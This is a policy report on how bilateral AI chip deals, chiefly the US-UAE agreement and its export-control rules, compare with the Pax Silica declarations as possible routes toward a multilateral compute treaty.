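# From Bilateral Compute-Sharing Deals to an International Compute Treaty

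## Computing power and the kinds of agreement about it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. A few firms make the chips and a few governments decide where those firms may ship them, so other states have begun to bargain for a share. In most deals so far, one state lets another buy chips, usually with conditions. A compute treaty would bind many states, and it could promise them access to compute, limit what they do with it, or both. How far the two-state deals can develop into such a treaty depends first on what sort of thing compute is.

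### Measuring compute

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which originally assisted a computer's main chip, according to PBS News' *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia's?* (2026). Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. Engineers rate a chip by the FLOP it can do per second, and a training run by the total FLOP it takes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in AI. Analysts use it as a yardstick, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up stocks of different chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

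The highest training-compute estimate that Our World in Data reports is about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its rated speed would need about nine months to perform that many operations. When a developer publishes no total, researchers can estimate it from the hardware and its use, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. About half of the notable models in the underlying database still have no figure, including many of the newest.

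### Why states can bargain over compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives what has become the standard account of why compute can be governed. Large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can stop others from using them. Computing power can be measured, so a contract or law can specify an amount. Very few companies can make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to ration because people can easily copy and share them. The same features make compute tradable, since a seller can ship the chips or keep them and rent out hours on them to a customer in another country.

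Compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised military systems could pose major risks with little compute. Measuring compute also relies largely on trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on totals reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them.

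A few states have bargaining power because so few companies supply AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, a US company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes the ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened their rules on exporting advanced chipmaking technology to China, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. High-end memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, are also bottlenecks, which the research group Epoch AI tracks in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

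China is building its own supply chain, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Any other state that wants large amounts of compute therefore has to deal, directly or through a company, with the United States and a handful of its partners.

### Who holds the world's compute

The most widely quoted shares of world AI compute come from *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It put US firms at nearly three quarters of the total in October 2025, China at 15% and Europe at 5%. The memo behind the post, the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives the same figures but assigns the 5% to the European Union.

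These figures are less reliable than they look. They closely match Epoch AI's May 2025 count, but that count measured where chip clusters were located, while the post and the memo describe who controls them. The dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, although its compilers thought the distribution was broadly representative.

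In a newer count based on customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker.

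Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading US cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

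There is no comparable new measurement for Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also uses a figure of about 5%, but as an assumption. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic.

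The US share of computing power is about three quarters by most counts, China's is between 5% and 15% depending on the measure, and Europe's is probably near 5%. The American lead may still be widening. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US share to reach 80% by 2028. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that only 32 countries host data centres with the compute that advanced AI needs.

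### Owning, renting and controlling

A state that asks for compute may want to own chips, rent time on someone else's, or control who else can own or rent them. A deal that provides one of these may not help the state get the others.

Renting compute is enough to build the best models in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. But the OECD.AI post warns that a foreign supplier can restrict or withdraw access at any time. Owning chips protects against a sudden cut-off, but it is expensive and the protection doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so an owner who stops buying soon holds a trivial share of the total.

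Control is the rarest of the three, and it belongs to the state that can stop the next shipment. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which of them each country's firms and territory can claim. Swiss-headquartered companies occupy nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. In Vietnam the ratio of company positions to territorial ones is one to four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor a facility's location establishes government control on its own. The huge campus planned in Abu Dhabi under the US-UAE deal, for instance, will stand on Emirati land, but US companies will help to run it.

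### Two states, some states, all states

Agreements about compute differ in how many states they include and in how firmly they bind.

A bilateral arrangement is an agreement, memorandum or licensing deal between two states. In a hub-and-spoke pattern, one state has many of these arrangements while its partners have few with each other, and the hub can set different terms for each partner. A plurilateral agreement joins a limited group of states, which may or may not admit others. A multilateral agreement is open to any state on common terms. Accession means joining an existing agreement. Some agreements have a participation threshold, which delays their start until enough states, or states with a large enough share of the activity covered, have joined. This reassures early signatories that they will not bear the burden alone.

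Separately, these arrangements differ in how strongly they bind governments. A political declaration is a signed statement of what governments intend, and a government that changes its mind breaks no law. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country. It has legal force under the exporting government's own law, and that government sets the conditions and can change them, even where the licence carries out a promise to another state. A treaty creates duties between states under international law. A party can usually leave, but only by following the rules for withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides or with every party's consent. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, a state may withdraw only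 if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

Size and force do not go together. Two states can conclude a treaty, and a hundred can sign a declaration.

In early December 2026, no multilateral treaty specifically on compute was in force. When Ansari surveyed the field in April, international proposals on compute were still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Governments instead have licences, memoranda and declarations.

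### Access and restraint

People who call for a compute treaty do not all want the same thing. Some want an access commitment, a promise to supply chips, data-centre capacity or computing time. An invented clause of this kind might run:

> Each supplying Party shall offer the other Parties, at published prices, at least 5% of the AI computing time sold from its territory each year.

Others want a restraint commitment, a promise to limit, license or report certain uses or holdings of compute. Again an invented example:

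> No Party shall allow a training run above 10^27 FLOP on its territory unless it has licensed the run and notified the other Parties.

The access clause burdens the suppliers, while the restraint clause most burdens the states able to train the largest models. A customer who does not get the promised hours notices at once, but one of those states could break the restraint clause in secret. That clause therefore needs verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments. Ansari finds that the technology for this is not ready. The tools a treaty would most need, such as meters built into the chips, are also the least mature. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

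Both kinds of clause also become outdated quickly. A fixed number of chips promised by a supplier is a smaller share of the world's compute every year, so a percentage holds its value better. A fixed FLOP limit, by contrast, covers more models as training runs grow. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at about 94 times that. Finke, whose model treaty is a pure restraint agreement, would have the parties raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Finke also concedes that a cap would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

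States can trade a promise of restraint for a promise to share. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise in return to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches a counterpart for AI in which serious violators could lose access to shared pools of compute. Many proposals add benefit sharing, which gives states without advanced AI a share of its resources, services or income.

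Bilateral chip deals already combine access with restraint, since the buyer gets chips and accepts limits on who may use them. But the seller accepts no limit on its own training runs. A restraint treaty in Finke's sense would bind sellers too, which is a much bigger step than adding more buyers.

### Four possible routes

One way to reach a wider agreement is for a supplier to extend its bilateral deals until its partners form a group with common terms. The US-led grouping Pax Silica is a step toward this, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want a coalition of democracies that would pool sites, power generation, capital and supply chains. This approach gives members access to computing power, and its restrictions apply mostly to what they pass to outsiders.

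China has favoured a different starting point, an organization open to all states and based in Shanghai. Such a body can be multilateral from its first day, but the access it can offer depends on how much compute its members contribute.

Middle powers could also pool their computing power. A middle power here is a state with significant economic or technical weight, other than the United States or China, though *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition. The Paris Peace Forum argues that such states could build competitive models together. They would share access to computing power with each other but still buy most of their chips from the same few suppliers.

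In the last route, the United States and China first agree to restraints, and other states join afterwards. Finke imagines the NATO members and China being the first to sign a cap on training, and expects them to press the remaining states to sign because the gravest risks from AI threaten all of humanity, not only the states that develop it.

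## How a bilateral chip agreement works: the United States and the United Arab Emirates

The chip agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) started in May 2025 as a four-paragraph public statement. By July 2026 it had grown into a detailed export rule that lists companies by name. Under the agreement, the UAE gets AI chips, and in return it invests in American data centres and accepts limits on who may use the chips.

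### From one scheme to separate deals

The deal replaced an attempt to set terms for every country at once. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, some with much easier terms than others. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

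Two days later, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a huge AI campus and a new agreement between the two governments. Under the draft terms, one Emirati company, G42, would get three or four times as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

### The May 2025 framework

In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States promises to help launch a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster must meet American security standards. The two governments also agree to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does not include the number of chips, delivery dates or a procedure for disputes.

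According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus covers ten square miles, and G42 builds it and runs it with US companies. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers may use its computing power, and the two governments will work together to check who the customers are. G42 is close to the Emirati state. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and its shareholders include the ruling family and a sovereign wealth fund.

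The often-repeated figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed sources who described a draft agreement to Reuters. They said it covered Nvidia's most advanced chips and would run from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, and US companies with data centres in the UAE would share the rest. The negotiators had not yet settled what counted as an advanced chip, which was a large gap because a new generation can be several times as powerful as the one before.

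Bloomberg's sources expected G42 to be able to buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal (carried by Fortune, 2025). If that was a fifth of the total, the whole allocation would have been 5 million to 7.5 million. Stanford HAI later counted 17.1 million worldwide.

The UAE pays for this access partly with investment, but accounts of what it owes differ. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. Reuters' sources said G42 must build a similar facility in the United States for every one it builds in the UAE. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that the UAE would match the value of the chips it receives dollar for dollar.

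Matching a data centre's full capacity costs more than matching the price of its chips, because a data centre also needs buildings, power and cooling. The framework text has no matching clause. The investments support a broader Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, which the UAE had not broken down into specific projects by October 2025.

### How much electricity the chips need

The number of chips and the size of the campus can be checked against each other. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a data centre of 100 megawatts. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate:

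- 100,000 chips, G42's reported yearly share, need about 290 megawatts;
- 500,000 chips, the reported yearly total, need about 1.4 gigawatts;
- 1.5 million chips, three years' supply, need about 4.3 gigawatts.

Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, calculated that the 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. That gives a different ratio of 2 kilowatts per chip, at which 500,000 chips would need only 1 gigawatt. But Heim's figure was a maximum, and the GB300 chips that the United States later licensed draw more power than the B200, so 1.4 gigawatts is the better estimate for 500,000 GB300s.

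By either ratio, three years of deliveries would fill most of the planned campus. The reported chip numbers therefore fit the published plan, though neither government has put them in a public agreement.

### Licences and first deliveries

Even with the framework in place, older US rules required a licence for chip sales to the UAE. The Commerce Department was slow to issue licences, and the first ones, in October 2025, included no chips for G42. The Star's sources expected later licences to depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed.

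In November, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the figure as 35,000 each, which agrees with Just Security's estimate of 100 megawatts in each country, although the statement could also be read as allowing 35,000 in total. For G42, 35,000 was about a third of one year's share under the draft deal. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, was to monitor them.

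In May 2026, a year after the framework, the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that a first batch of chips had been delivered, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The ambassador did not say how many chips it contained, and Just Security found that G42 had received no others before the rules changed in July. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to start operating in 2026. G42's 35,000 chips would use a fifth of that capacity.

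### The July 2026 rule

US export regulations sort countries into groups. Group A:5 consists mostly of long-standing allies in Europe and Asia, and exporters can send them many sensitive goods without applying for a licence each time. The D groups are for countries that raise concerns about, for example, chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4). Group D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

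On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, in a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The Bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. These official reasons had little to do with AI. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) also pointed to the revenue US technology companies could expect.

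For AI chips, though, the UAE did not get the full benefit of its new group. A sale still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list called Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods without a licence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
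| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | Lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| Any other company | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The "other sensitive goods" include military items, some satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. Exporters ship them under an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces the individual licence with conditions and record-keeping.

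A company that wants to join the list asks the Bureau for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They consider US national security and foreign policy, and the company's compliance record. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, is not on the list, but the Bureau "intends to favorably review" licence applications that involve it.

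The approvals of G42 and Core42 run for 270 days. In the explanation published with the rule, the Bureau says the two companies must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be mostly owned by US investors. But the note in the list doesn't mention ownership and ends the approvals on that date unless the Bureau announces otherwise, so even a G42 with American owners would apparently need a further notice to keep its approval.

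### Why a worldwide requirement applied only in some places

When the July rule came out, US regulations still required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced that requirement. The press release of May 2025 left it in place, but the Bureau had decided to enforce it only for certain destinations and buyers.

Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. They also needed one to sell to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever those companies operated. Hogan Lovells traces this restriction on buyers to a rule of November 2023, and the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied. In the summer of 2026, a Brazilian company could therefore import Nvidia's best chips without a licence,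 regardless of the regulations' wording, but the Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not.

Moving the UAE to A:5 would have taken it off the list of destinations where the requirement is enforced. The Bureau therefore stated that it would keep enforcing the requirement there, except for the recipients listed in Supplement No. 8.

The Trump administration had meanwhile considered a general scheme of its own. A draft reported in March 2026 would have graded the requirements by number of chips, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000. For GB300s, those thresholds correspond to data centres of about 3 and 570 megawatts. The tiers never took effect. On 13 March the Bureau withdrew a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it had sent for White House review on 26 February, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule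 was meant to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule with "a more streamlined framework". Its subject and timing suggest but do not confirm that it was the draft with the tiers.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, Morgan Lewis reported. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The new rule also restored the earlier system, in which the licence requirement covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

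The same rule added a licence requirement for five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of chips being diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Brazilian company, for example, needed no licence in the summer but needs one now. Companies headquartered in the United States can still import chips into these countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

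The main purpose of the November rule was to close a gap between shipping chips and renting them out. A Chinese company that rents time in a foreign data centre never takes delivery of a chip, so controls on shipments alone do not stop it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

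Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts to serve such customers on that scale, even if its operator had no part in the original sale.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip training cluster. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several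 sites. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". According to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

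The UAE's privileges do not exempt it from this rule. Under the July rule, a listing in Supplement No. 8 does not override the part 744 controls on particular uses and users, and the Bureau has put the new remote-access control in part 744. G42 can import chips without a licence for most purposes, but its suppliers would need one if they knew the chips would serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

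### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia started in a similar position to the UAE. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced the Saudi promise to invest in the United States two days before the Emirati framework. Humain's licence in November had the same ceiling and general conditions as G42's, and Humain seems to have received its first chips sooner, in December 2025. But Humain had larger ambitions. It had advertised a plan for 600,000 chips over three years, and the licence covered about 6% of that.

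In July 2026, the United States stopped requiring licences for most purchases by the UAE's government and main AI companies, but gave Saudi Arabia no comparable upgrade. Just Security doubts the difference can last, and expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE has. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if they succeed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already described the November licences as a regulatory precedent. Bilateral terms can spread this way without joint negotiation, but each new country would still be making its own deal with Washington.

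### The arguments over separate deals

Bilateral deals should be quick because only two governments have to agree. The United States and the UAE did agree on a framework within days of the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but G42 waited six months for a licence and about a year for chips. Just Security attributes much of the delay to disputes inside the US government. Adding more countries to the negotiations would not have solved that problem, although a general rule with fixed deadlines might have.

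A better argument is that releasing chips in batches gives the supplier leverage. It can demand something before each new batch, which it could not do if a treaty obliged it to deliver a fixed amount each year. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. The July rule gave up much of this leverage, though the expiry date for G42 and Core42 preserves some.

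Safeguards can also be tailored to a particular buyer. In 2024 G42 and Microsoft accepted binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, under an assurance agreement developed with both governments. G42 is now testing a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, that is supposed to show US partners in real time who is using its American chips. A US official, Jacob Helberg, praised it as "a voluntary framework", but being voluntary is also a weakness, because G42 could presumably stop the monitoring. The most favourable descriptions come from interested parties. Core42's chief executive, for example, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

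Just Security takes the opposite view. The earlier limits on remote access by Chinese users were conditions of export licences, and they ended with those licences. With less legal authority in the Gulf, the US government may also find it harder to protect the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. The November rule addresses part of this criticism by restricting large-scale Chinese use of the chips whether or not the buyer needs an import licence, but it does not restore the reporting and security conditions of the old licences.

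Just Security also argues that the United States received little in return for the July upgrade. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The Bureau responds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, but the UAE had already made that promise in 2025. Just Security reports that, before the November licences, G42's chairman paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business set up by relatives of Trump and of the envoy Steve Witkoff. It does not show that this affected any decision, but outsiders can't easily rule that out when a few officials can grant access case by case.

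War has added the risk of physical attack, which export rules cannot remove. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. A Just Security analysis modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital invested. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Work on the Abu Dhabi campus has continued, however. The attacks are a reason for a wider agreement to spread shared computing power over several regions, even if one of them has the cheapest energy.

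### What a wider agreement could copy

The approval list would be fairly easy to adapt. A group of states could publish its own list of trusted recipients, with an application procedure, a 30-day deadline and an expiry date that forces a review. A joint body would have to make the decisions in place of the US Secretary of Commerce, and the criteria would have to refer to the members' common security. The requirement to become a US company would have to be dropped, but members could agree on ownership rules that apply to everyone.

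The remote-access threshold could also carry over, since any member can calculate total processing performance from a chip's specifications. Agreeing on whom to exclude would be harder, because the American rule uses the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which other members may not share. Monitoring like G42's could become a condition of membership, with reports going to all members. Matching investment would suit only rich states. The UAE can offer to finance a gigawatt of data centres abroad in exchange for a gigawatt at home, but very few other countries can.

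The supply of chips depends on American discretion. The UAE, which joined the US-led Pax Silica grouping in January 2026, has no published guarantee of any number of chips in any year. The Bureau decided when to issue licences, which requirements to enforce and which country group the UAE belonged in. Its July rule took effect the day it was announced, without a public comment period, and another rule could reverse it just as fast. To offer real access, a wider agreement would have to replace this discretion with a promised quantity or share of chips, and require notice and a hearing before a supplier could cut a member off.

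## From bilateral texts to a group of states: Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mineral refining to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Members sign a common declaration, but each still gets its AI chips under the rules Washington applies to it, as the UAE does. The group also provides the clearest example so far of a bilateral AI text becoming a plurilateral one. An agreement between India and the United States in February 2026 became the model for a statement that 35 governments signed in June.

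### From seven signatories to 27

The day before the first Pax Silica summit, Japan and the United States signed the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It describes their economic cooperation as groundwork for a "potential expansion of our bilateral efforts" to other partners. The two governments attached the Pax Silica Declaration, which seven states signed the next day. By the end of July 2026, another 19 states and the European Union had joined them.

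| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| February | India | 10 |
| March to May | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 26 |
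| July | Italy | 27 |

Published counts differ slightly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories in August. The difference probably dates from June. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) reports that the State Department named ten new signatories in the week of the second summit, while the table has twelve for that month.

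States seem to join when the United States wants them. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) notes that India took no part in the December summit and that the US ambassador announced in January that India would be invited. The Declaration has no accession clause or membership criteria.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), the early members each brought something the supply chain needs. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and capital. The Atlantic Council also warned that the group depended on non-members for minerals. The countries that joined in June, including Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, partly filled that gap.

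The Netherlands, where ASML makes its chip-printing machines, attended the first summit but remained a non-signing partner for months. In June Helberg announced that the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission had joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, takes part in the group but has not signed.

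### What the signatories promise about compute

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the full text in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The word "compute" appears once, in a list of areas where the signatories "encourage efforts to partner", alongside software, networks, manufacturing, logistics, minerals and energy. Data centres also appear once, as part of the "trusted information networks" that the signatories "seek to build and deploy".

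The signatories come close to an access commitment in one sentence of the Declaration, where they state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and the Declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify a quantity, price or date. A government that applied for 10,000 chips and received none could not show that the signatories had broken a promise.

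Pax Silica contains even less on restraint. The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access to sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own export rules. No signatory accepts a limit on training runs or a duty to report them.

The Declaration is a political declaration, not a treaty. Its verbs are mostly "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and it has no provisions on ratification, entry into force, disputes or withdrawal, which a treaty would normally contain. The wording has not become firmer as the group has grown. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* is almost identical to the Australian version, apart from a phrase about investment security.

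Bhandari sees a reversal in US policy towards India. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put India in its second tier, where countries could get advanced chips only under licence, whereas the Declaration offers trusted partners the full stack with no licensing requirement "yet". But the US had dropped that rule nine months before India signed, so India did not need Pax Silica to escape the limit.

Singapore's experience is better evidence of what membership is worth. Singapore was a founding signatory and signed the group's second declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the new US export rule required a licence for advanced chips going there. The United States could still restrict, on its own, whatever access Singapore had as a trusted partner.

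### How an India-US text gained 35 signatories

India signed the Declaration on 20 February 2026, at the end of an international AI summit in New Delhi. On the same day, India and the United States issued an addendum, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership, the text of which appears in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* (2026). At the second Pax Silica summit in Washington, on 25 and 26 June, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The June statement has the same three-part structure as the February addendum and shares whole phrases with it, so it was clearly based on the earlier text.

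| Subject | India and the United States, February | 35 governments, June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Minerals, energy, compute and chip manufacturing as the "physical backbone" of AI | Same wording | Kept |
| Data centres | Enable industry partnerships and investment | Same wording | Kept |
| Compute | "cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI" | "expand access to AI compute" | Clearer aim; processors and development dropped |
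| AI models | Advance innovation in models | Advance innovation in "trusted" models, open and closed | Qualified |
| Regulation | "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that favour innovation | "support the adoption" of such policies | Weakened |
| Supply chains | Cooperate "under the Pax Silica framework"; explore joint projects | Cooperate, including on joint research | Pax Silica dropped; "exploring" dropped |
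| Exports | Nothing | Explore exporting the AI stack jointly | Added |
| Investment | Endeavour to ease cross-border venture capital | Same aim | Kept |
| Shared values | Democracy, liberty, free enterprise | Entrepreneurship, innovation, fair competition | Democracy and liberty dropped |

In the compute clause, "expand" is stronger than "cooperate on" because an observer could in principle measure the result. In both texts, though, the governments only "intend to work together" towards it, and neither text gives an amount or names a supplier.

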